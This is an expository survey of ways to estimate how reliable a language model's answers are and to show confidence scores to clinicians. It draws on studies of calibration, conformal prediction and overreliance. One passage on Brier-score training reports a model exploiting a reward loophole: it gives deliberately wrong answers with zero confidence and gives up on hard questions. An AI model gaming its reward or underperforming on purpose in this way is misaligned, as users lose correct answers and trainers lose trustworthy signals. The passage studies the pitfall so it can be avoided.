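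Reasoning causes a different problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a model's final answer after it had reasoned. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. On questions that required combining several documents, it was 0.72, but the ECE was 0.36. Their explanation is that a model has usually committed to its answer before writing it down.

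The token probability of an answer also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang measured it for the same answers under different prompts, and the average was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had produced the answers. A threshold set under one of these prompts would not work under the other.

### Repeated answers and their meanings

Sampling agreement needs only ordinary text access, but every extra sample requires another call to the model. It is also a coarse measure, since three extra samples give only four possible scores, from none agreeing with the original answer to all three.

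Software that measures agreement also needs a rule for deciding when two answers match. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the cause of a patient's chest pain and answers "heart attack" six times, "myocardial infarction" three times and "pulmonary embolism" once. The first two mean the same thing, so agreement is 90%, but a program that compares spellings would report 60%.

Semantic entropy handles this by grouping answers by meaning. A small language model checks whether each answer implies the other, and the software puts two answers in the same group only if the implication holds both ways. It then calculates how spread out the groups are:

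$$H = -\sum_{m} p_m \log_2 p_m$$

Here *p_m* is the share of samples with meaning *m*. In the example, the entropy is 1.30 bits when the software compares spellings and 0.47 bits when it compares meanings. Ghosh and colleagues cite work in which semantic entropy detected false content better than raw token probability did. Savage, Wang and Gallo used the same idea when they compared meanings on patient scenarios.

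If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, whether they are right or wrong. In a September 2026 study, Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the 99 trivia questions described earlier, then drew three more answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight.

Directly stated confidence did as well as or better than most of the costlier methods:

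| Signal | Calls per question | DeepSeek Flash AUROC | DeepSeek Flash ECE | Claude Sonnet 5 AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Stated in a separate call | 2 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 4 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

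The last row averages stated confidence and agreement with equal weight. This slightly improved the ranking for DeepSeek and slightly worsened it for Claude, though both changes could be due to chance. So no fixed mixture worked for both model families. As described earlier, switching to an equivalent prompt can still move an answer's stated confidence across the threshold.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) found more benefit from mixtures in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. Across three reasoning models and 17 tasks, agreement was again weaker than stated confidence with a moderate number of samples. But combining the two signals over two samples raised the AUROC by up to 12 points on average, and beat either signal alone even when that signal used far more samples. The gains were largest in mathematics. Meyer and colleagues had little room for a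 gain that large, because DeepSeek's AUROC was already 0.96. A mixture is therefore most worth testing where stated confidence ranks answers poorly, with weights chosen on local cases.

### Confidence in competing answers

A model may state high confidence in any plausible answer it is given. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know when Kang Ji-hwan was born. It might assign 60% to 1980 and, in a separate call, 60% to 1990. The two years can't both be right, so the total of 120% is evidence that the model is guessing.

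Their method, distractor-normalized coherence (DINCO), has the model produce several alternatives (the "distractors") and rate each one in a separate call. The software divides the confidence in the main answer by the total:

$$\text{normalized confidence} = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w_c\, f(c)\right)}$$

Here *f* is the model's confidence in a claim, *c*₀ is the main answer and *c* is a distractor. The weight *w_c* shrinks when a distractor repeats another one or doesn't contradict the main answer, so that rewordings don't inflate the total. With one distractor at full weight, a confidence of 60% becomes 50%. If the model rates its answer at 95% and two distractors at 90% and 75%, its confidence in the answer falls to 37%. The final DINCO score is the average of this adjusted confidence and sampling agreement.

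The model has to rate each candidate in a separate call. If it rates them all together, it can adjust the percentages to add up to 100%, which hides the contradiction.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the method on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, with a budget of ten for the methods that use several samples or candidates:

| Method | Needs token probabilities | GPT-4.1 ECE | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash AUROC |
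|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in several candidates at once | no | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | yes | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Token probability of the answer | yes | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Sampling agreement | no | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| DINCO, text only | no | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| DINCO, full version | yes | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The full version had the best or nearly the best calibration and ranked answers about as well as token probability did. The text-only version was better calibrated than sampling agreement but ranked answers worse. On these figures, a builder who needs to pick out errors and has no token probabilities would do better with sampling agreement.

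On trivia questions with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreement across 100 samples still performed worse than DINCO with ten calls, and it used 7.6 times as much compute. DINCO also gave different scores to 99.8% of pairs of answers, compared with 67% for P(True), so it offers many more possible thresholds. But it can't catch an error when the model has high confidence in a wrong answer and low confidence in every alternative.

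### Probes on internal activations

The probes that researchers use to study a model's activations can also serve as a reliability signal. Running a probe takes little compute, but training one requires a set of graded answers and access to the activations, which in practice usually means an open model.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 4B's answers to 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on 1,000 others. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for a measure of the model's uncertainty about its first token. The main probe had an AUROC of 0.81, although other choices of layer and token gave values from 0.62 to 0.84.

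Probes can do much worse on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues trained one on a model that had learned to answer questions from several documents. The probe's AUROC was 0.55 on those questions and 0.53 on six other sets. A classifier as large as the model scored 0.66 on the familiar questions and 0.58 on the others. A hospital that trains a probe on chest scans therefore has no reason to trust it on brain scans before testing it on them.

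### Recalibration on local cases

Recalibration replaces each score with the accuracy the hospital has observed at that score. It works with any model and costs no extra calls, but it needs marked cases. Suppose the hospital checks 500 answers and finds this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 400 | 340 | 85 |
| 80 | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The correction lowers the ECE from 0.12 to 0 on these cases. A doctor who sees "85%" now has a fair idea of the risk, and software with a threshold of 90 stops accepting 60 wrong answers. But the 340 right answers and 60 wrong ones that shared a score of 95 now share a score of 85, so a threshold still can't separate them, and the AUROC stays at 0.63. The corrected score is also only an estimate from 400 answers, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 88%.

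A smooth curve fitted to the scores has the same limit if it rises throughout, because it keeps the answers in the same order.

Extra information can break the tie. If half of the 400 answers concern blood tests and 97% of those are right, while the other half concern scans and 73% are right, the hospital can give the two groups different scores. Knowing the type of case is then what improves the ranking. The kidney-injury calibrator similarly added the confidence of a second prediction program to the model's own.

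### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the software scores each diagnosis on a fixed list, for example by its token probability. The hospital takes 99 past cases and notes the score of the correct diagnosis in each. The tenth-lowest score is the cutoff. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis that scores at or above the cutoff.

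The 99 scores leave 100 gaps into which the score of the new patient's correct diagnosis could fall. If the new case is like the old ones, each gap is equally likely, and only ten of them lie below the cutoff. The set therefore contains the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. For an allowed miss rate α, the general guarantee is

$$P(\text{correct answer is in the set}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, but a poor score leads to long lists. If every diagnosis always had the same score, the software would list them all.

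Its main assumption is exchangeability, meaning the new case could have appeared anywhere among the old ones without standing out statistically. If the hospital starts to receive more difficult referrals, as in the earlier example, the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee is also an average over patients, so it can fail for a subgroup, including the cases a hospital most wants to close automatically. Suppose the sets miss the correct diagnosis in 100 of 1,000 cases, as a 90% guarantee allows. If 400 sets contain a single diagnosis and 60 of those are wrong, a hospital that closes those 400 cases has an error rate of 15% among them. The hospital has to measure that rate directly to control errors in the cases it closes.

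### Comparison with a different model

A second model may not make the same mistakes as the first. The simplest check is to have both models answer the question and accept the answer only if they agree, which takes one extra call.

The value of checking whether two models agree depends on how often they make the same error. Suppose each is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about ten cases, and at most about 1.2% of the matching answers are wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 50 cases and their other errors fall on different cases, they agree on 900 cases and 5.6% of those answers are wrong. Models with similar training data may well share errors, so a hospital using this check has to measure the overlap on its own cases.

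*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a version that takes less computation, in which the second model reads the first one's answer without generating its own. The software flags a likely error if the second model assigns a very low probability to the words of the answer, for example to "1942" where the first model had confidently given that year. Only the second model has to provide token probabilities, so the first can be a closed service. The signal can be computed without marked answers, but the hospital still needs some to find the error rate among answers that pass. Like any token probability, the signal is also sensitive to wording.

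The results of several models on a question can show how hard it is. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, had 20 models answer 100 difficult medical questions and estimated each question's difficulty from the results. They then asked each model for the chance that its answer was wrong, with or without the difficulty estimate. Including the estimate brought the models' stated chances of error significantly closer to the error rates that their ability and the question's difficulty implied. Asking the models to reflect on the answer first had no significant effect, and it made Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated chances worse.

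This result probably overstates the benefit. Chen and colleagues derived the target error rates from the same difficulty estimates that they put in the prompt, so a model could improve just by repeating those estimates. For a new patient, the hospital would also have to run several models to get a difficulty estimate, and could then compare their answers directly.

### Records, sources and calculations

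All the signals so far come from language models. An outside check compares the answer with something that doesn't depend on what a model learned in training. For example, software can look up whether a patient has a recorded penicillin allergy before accepting a prescription. It can also recalculate a dose of 15 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 20 kg and reject anything other than 300 mg. These checks work with any model and can catch an error that the model would repeat every time.

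Checks against a record or formula cover only what that record or formula covers. Recalculating the dose doesn't reveal that someone entered the child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, and an allergy list doesn't help with a diagnosis. Reference answers can also be wrong. Meyer and colleagues found that their question set listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model's answer of eight was correct.

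Checking free text against a source is harder because something has to interpret both. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims, each with a confidence, and had Claude Sonnet 5 check them against Wikipedia articles. Claude labelled 20 claims as contradicted. The researchers read those 20 and found that the articles contradicted only five, supported some of the others and did not settle the rest. They did not reread the claims Claude had labelled as supported, so nobody knows how many errors it missed.

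DeepSeek's average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the five contradicted ones, but it was at least 90% for one of the five. The source check could therefore catch an error that a 90% confidence threshold would accept, but it sent a person three false alarms for every real contradiction. For another 12 claims, the article didn't contain enough information to decide.

### Training a model to state honest probabilities

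Training can change stated confidence itself. A proper scoring rule is a reward that is highest on average when the stated probability equals the true one. The Brier score is the usual choice. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*. The reward is −(1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong, so the average is

$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

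The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the term before it is zero only when *q* = *p*. If the true chance is 70%, stating 70% earns −0.21 on average, while stating 95% earns −0.27. If the penalty were the plain gap between *q* and the outcome instead of its square, stating 100% would earn −0.30 on average and stating 70% would earn −0.42, so exaggerating would earn more.

The Brier score on its own has a loophole. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Damani and colleagues close it by adding one point for a right answer. With an honest probability, the average reward becomes

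$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with *p*, so the model earns most by giving the answer that is most likely to be right.

If the Brier penalty counts twice as much as the reward for a right answer, the average reward is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns zero, so the model earns more reward by giving up on hard questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports this effect in a three-billion-parameter model. With the double penalty, the model's accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest document questions and to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems. With the Brier score alone, accuracy was close to zero on every question set. With equal weights, it stayed close to that of a model trained only for right answers.

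Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions, many of which lacked some of the documents needed to answer them. The reward with the Brier term cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and cost only one point of accuracy. The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar tasks, as it was in a later study by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*:

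| Study and training | ECE, familiar tasks | AUROC, familiar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues: right answers and Brier score | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Wang and colleagues: right answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Wang and colleagues: right answers and Brier score | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
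| Wang and colleagues: same, after a preparatory stage | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and found that its confidence scores still clustered at a few high values after training with the Brier score. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces. Before training, the model gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its replies, so it had little chance to learn when low confidence would be rewarded.

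The preparatory stage first teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. The target confidence for each reply is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). The training set contains equal numbers of replies for each target value. This stage improved both calibration and ranking for all five reward methods tested. On unfamiliar tasks, however, the ECE was still between 0.17 and 0.19, far too high to assume that replies above a confidence threshold of 95 are correct at least 95% of the time.

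Cacioli had a similar shortage of low scores when trying to train Gemma 3 4B to report its own sampling agreement. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. Because of the filtering, nearly all the targets were high, and the model learned to state high confidence whatever the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and its accuracy from 57% to 50%.

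Cacioli then made another, unplanned attempt with all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.77 on new trivia questions and to 0.62 on academic questions, but accuracy on the trivia questions again fell to 50%. The model gave almost every trivia answer a score of 5 or 95, and 77% of those scored 95 were right. The training targets came from an answer key, so they measured how often the sampled answers were right. Agreement between samples cannot show this when a model repeats an error.

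These training results come from models with at most eight billion parameters. A hospital that uses a closed commercial model usually can't train it this way and depends on the provider to do so.

### Choosing a signal

Access rules out several options at once, so it is the natural place to start:

| What the builder has | What to test | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text access and one call per case | Stated confidence, recalibrated on local cases | Right and wrong answers share a score |
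| Text access and several calls per case | Stated confidence combined with repeated answers | The model repeats its error |
| Token probabilities and short, fixed answers | Probability of the chosen option | Long reasoning or a new prompt makes it uninformative |
| An open model and thousands of marked cases | A probe, or training with a Brier reward | Performance drops on new kinds of case |
| A reliable record or formula | A direct check | The record or the input is wrong |

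Extra calls to the model are often cheap compared with the work they could save. If a review costs a hospital £10 and a call costs 1p, ten extra calls add 10p per case, which the hospital recovers if they spare it one review in every hundred cases. For a service that answers millions of trivial questions and reviews none of them, ten extra calls per question might cost more than the errors do.

When the score only decides which cases a person reads first, a signal that ranks answers moderately well is useful, and the model's stated confidence may be enough. When answers with high scores go unchecked, the most dangerous errors are the ones the model makes consistently. More samples from the same model won't reveal these errors, so the builder would do better to add a second model that makes different errors or, if a relevant record exists, to check answers against it.

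The builder can compare the signals by testing them on the same cases, with answers already marked right or wrong, and counting how many answers each signal accepts at the error rate the hospital can tolerate. A new signal is worth adding only if it catches errors that the existing one misses, and a high AUROC alone doesn't show that.

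## Showing confidence to clinicians and other users

A hospital may show a model's confidence score to a clinician instead of letting software act on it. The score is then useful only if it improves the clinician's decisions. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that, because the result also depends on what the clinician knows and how they interpret the score.

### What a score must do for a team

Suppose a clinician is right on 80% of cases and a model on 85%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases:

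| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 680 | 120 |
| Clinician wrong | 170 | 30 |

A clinician who always follows the model gets 850 of 1,000 cases right. One who could always choose correctly between the model's answer and their own would get 970. The 120 extra cases are those where the clinician is right and the model is wrong, so the confidence score has to show when to follow the model. A score of 85 on every answer doesn't help with this, so the clinician's best policy is still to follow the model every time.

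Suppose the model gives a high score to 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. It is right on 94% of the 725 high-scored cases and 62% of the 275 low-scored ones. A clinician who follows the model on the high-scored cases and uses their own judgement on the rest gets 680 of the first group and 220 of the second right, for a total of 900 out of 1,000.

This gain disappears if the model's doubtful cases are also hard for the clinician. If the clinician is right on only 55% of the low-scored cases, following the model is still better there, so the score doesn't help. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite an experiment in which users accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases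 as the system.

Researchers rarely test whether showing a confidence score helps people make decisions. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, all proposed as ways to help users decide. They found few studies with human participants. Of the 22 question sets the papers commonly used, 15 were multiple choice, and none involved decisions with serious consequences. They also cite a proof of the condition under which a person and an algorithm together can outperform either alone. A calibrated or accurate model does not always meet that condition.

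### What people infer from a model's explanation

When an application shows no confidence score, people judge the answer by its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 301 participants did this. In the first experiment, 122 of them each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities (or P(True), for the trivia questions), which the participants did not see.

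| Model and questions | AUROC, model's probabilities | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, academic multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, academic multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. On easier questions, the same level of trust would have been closer to the models' actual accuracy.

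In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine words, containing only the answer and the phrase. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. But the extra text did not help them find errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

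Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates people made when the model's wording happened to match its internal probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This only simulated a model whose wording always matched its probability, and no participant used such a model.

Even in this subset, participants did not answer more questions correctly themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. A specialist such as a cardiologist may know one, so matched wording could help them more than it helped these participants.

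### Hedges that help and hedges that mislead

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Some saw answers with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but…"), some saw answers with impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but…"), and some saw answers without hedges. First-person hedges made people agree with the system less often and answer more questions correctly. According to an exploratory analysis, they answered more questions correctly because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

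The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to consult other sources. Random hedging would be less useful with a model that is nearly always right, because it would mostly make people doubt correct answers.

Poelitz and colleagues compared well-placed hedges with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. In their puzzle task, a person described a piece and an AI system had to pick it out of 24 similar ones. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and judged whether the system had picked the right piece. When they read the system's usual messages and could not see the board, they accepted 78% of wrong moves, and their judgements had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level.

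The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and a hedge on moves they knew to be wrong. With these changes, participants still accepted 36% of wrong moves, along with 74% of right ones. This is close to the best that hedging could achieve, since no real system can identify exactly which of its moves are wrong.

When the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, most of the benefit depended on a signal that detected errors with an AUROC of only about 0.55. Participants deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that they can do more harm than good. However, the participants were judging recordings and might have been more careful in a live task.

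### How people and models read "likely" and "unlikely"

A model can choose a suitable phrase and still mislead a reader who takes it to mean a different probability. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to convert 11 probability phrases into percentages, and compared the replies with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

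Models also gave higher percentages than people for both "likely" and "unlikely". The two percentages added up to about 96 for models and 85 for people. A patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may therefore infer a lower risk than the model assigns to the word. The difference was slightly larger for negative words than for positive ones, but with only 19 models this could be due to chance.

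Individual readers can interpret the same word very differently, which averages don't show. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The same word can also suggest a higher probability when the outcome is worse. People took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. A hospital can't fix this by defining "possible" in its software, because patients will still interpret the word in light of the diagnosis.

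Models also fail to use hedges consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) allowed that a model might have its own meaning for each hedge. They tested 13 models on 11 question sets and measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by how rarely its repeated answers contradicted that sentence. They then calculated each model's average internal confidence for each hedge.

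These averages predicted internal confidence fairly well on new questions from the same set, with average errors of 8 to 16 points, but on other sets the errors were 12 to 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points, so a doctor who learns what its "probably" means in one kind of case can't rely on that meaning in another.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across question sets, but much of this similarity came from including sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For such models, software should treat hedging as a yes-or-no signal rather than build a scale from "probably", "perhaps" and "might".

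An assertive tone in a model's reasoning is no better a guide to whether its answer is right. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored from 0 to 1 how decisively seven models worded each step of their reasoning. An eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 0.67 on legal questions, where it was right 76% of the time, and 0.68 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was right 6% of the time. This model's tone did not distinguish the task it usually got right from the one it usually got wrong, so it could mislead readers, who may take a long, assured chain of reasoning as evidence of care.

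### Numbers, words, colours or no score

A numerical confidence score is the easiest display to correct, because the builder can recalibrate it on local cases. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) reports a preliminary test in which 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from a small model. The displayed confidence scores influenced whether they used the model's answers. Ulmer and colleagues warn that a number can suggest more precision than the system has and that people who struggle with numbers may misread it. Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misinterpret numerical and visual displays of uncertainty.

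Words are easier to read than numbers, but their meaning varies with the reader and the context. The software could choose the words based on a corrected confidence score instead of letting the model choose its own hedges. The wording would still need testing with its intended readers, because even changing "it's not clear" to "I'm not sure" affected how people used the answers.

Colour bands have less direct evidence to support them. Kim and colleagues cite a test of a music recommendation system that used wording and colour together. Accurate confidence signals increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance, but the test could not separate the effects of the colours and the words. A band also hides differences within it. If green covers every score from 90 to 100, a doctor can't see that some green answers are right 91% of the time and others 99%. The builder should place the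 boundary at the threshold for the decision and add a label such as "second reading needed". The label also helps colour-blind users.

Leaving out a confidence score avoids false precision, but people then judge answers by their fluency and length. Many applications add a general warning that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared such a disclaimer with more specific messages about risk in health searches. People who saw the specific messages generally reported less trust in language models relative to ordinary search, with the largest drop for medical questions. Explaining how the models work had no significant effect. Lower trust does not show that people caught more errors, and a warning that appears on every answer doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

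| Display | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The builder can correct it from local results | It can look more exact than it is |
| Words | People find them easy to read | Readers and models give them different meanings |
| Colour band | It can show which action to take | It hides differences within a band |
| General warning | It needs no score | It does not separate right answers from wrong ones |

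Users also want to know where a confidence score comes from. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a participant who had seen uncertainty scores beside answers to medical questions complained, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". A hospital could show both the corrected figure and its source by replacing "95% confident" with "340 of 400 past answers with this score were right".

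### Learning to correct a biased score

People may not need a calibrated confidence score if they learn from experience what it means. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people, who each saw 50 answers from a simulated AI system with a confidence score. Each answer named the colour with the most dots in an animation. Participants judged whether the answer was right and immediately learned whether they were correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how to read the score.

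The system was right half the time. In the standard version, its confidence scores centred on about 73% for right answers and 27% for wrong ones. They centred on 88% and 50% in the overconfident version, and on 50% and 12% in the underconfident version. In the reversed version, wrong answers had higher scores than right ones.

| Version of the score | Judgements correct, first 10 trials | Judgements correct, last 10 trials |
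|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard ones. The reversed score was much harder to learn. Late in the experiment, 44% of the people who saw it were still right on no more than 60% of trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions.

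Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that turns the displayed confidence *c* into the accuracy a person perceives, *v*:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the system and *w* is how strongly they respond to the score. With the overconfident score, average *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9. At a displayed 50% the last term is zero, so people treated 50% as about 65% at first and as about 13% by the end. They had learned to trust the system less and to respond more strongly to differences between scores.

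This is strong evidence that people can correct a biased scale, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The distributions that produced the scores imply an AUROC above 0.99, far better than most medical results for stated confidence. Participants also received immediate feedback on every judgement. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a reading was right, and may never learn the outcome of a case that the software closed. The hospital could give staff faster feedback through practice on past cases, and should repeat this after any model update that changes what the scores mean.

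Some researchers have proposed deliberately distorting the score. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) argues that advice can be more useful when its confidence is uncalibrated. This can happen when people ignore advice they should follow. Suppose a doctor has a 60% chance of being right alone but follows only advice marked 90% or higher. Raising an 80% score to 90% would then improve the doctor's decisions. Li and Steyvers' results suggest that the benefit might not last, because people who get feedback learn to discount inflated scores. Inflated scores would also mislead anyone else who took them literally.

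### When the advice to clinicians is wrong

The 97% in the opening example depends on the clinician's judgement staying independent after they see the model's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' judgement did not stay independent. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

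| Radiologists' experience | Readings right when the suggestion was right | Readings right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the opening example, the model is wrong on 150 of the 1,000 cases, and an independent clinician gets 120 of those right. At the rates in the last column, a very experienced reader would get only 68 of them right, and an inexperienced reader 30. The study's suggestions were simulated, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, so it measures how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how often a real product would mislead them.

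*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased responses removed much of that benefit.

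Recent randomised trials mostly test whether access to a model helps at all. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In a 2025 trial, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, diagnosis improved whether the AI system gave the first or second opinion. *AI Consilium* also describes a randomised study in which deliberately biased advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

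None of these reported comparisons tests advice with a confidence score against the same advice without one. They show that clinicians follow wrong advice, but not whether a score would have helped them avoid it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of the randomised evidence also comes from written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations.

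### Answering first and checking the evidence

A hospital can protect independent judgement by having clinicians record an answer before they see the model's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this arrangement with 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA and the sources it cited. The display described in the paper had no confidence score. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

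The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions when they used CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But the published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better by always following it. At least one of the two, physician or CORA, was right in 94% of cases, so the physicians fell well short of choosing the better answer each time, as in the opening example.

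The citations worked like a two-level score. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But physicians relied too heavily on apparent support:

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | A source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
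| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The bottom row rests on only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, so some physicians may have judged a source supportive because they had already begun to doubt their own answer. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat citations as proof, since a source can be genuine and relevant without settling the case.

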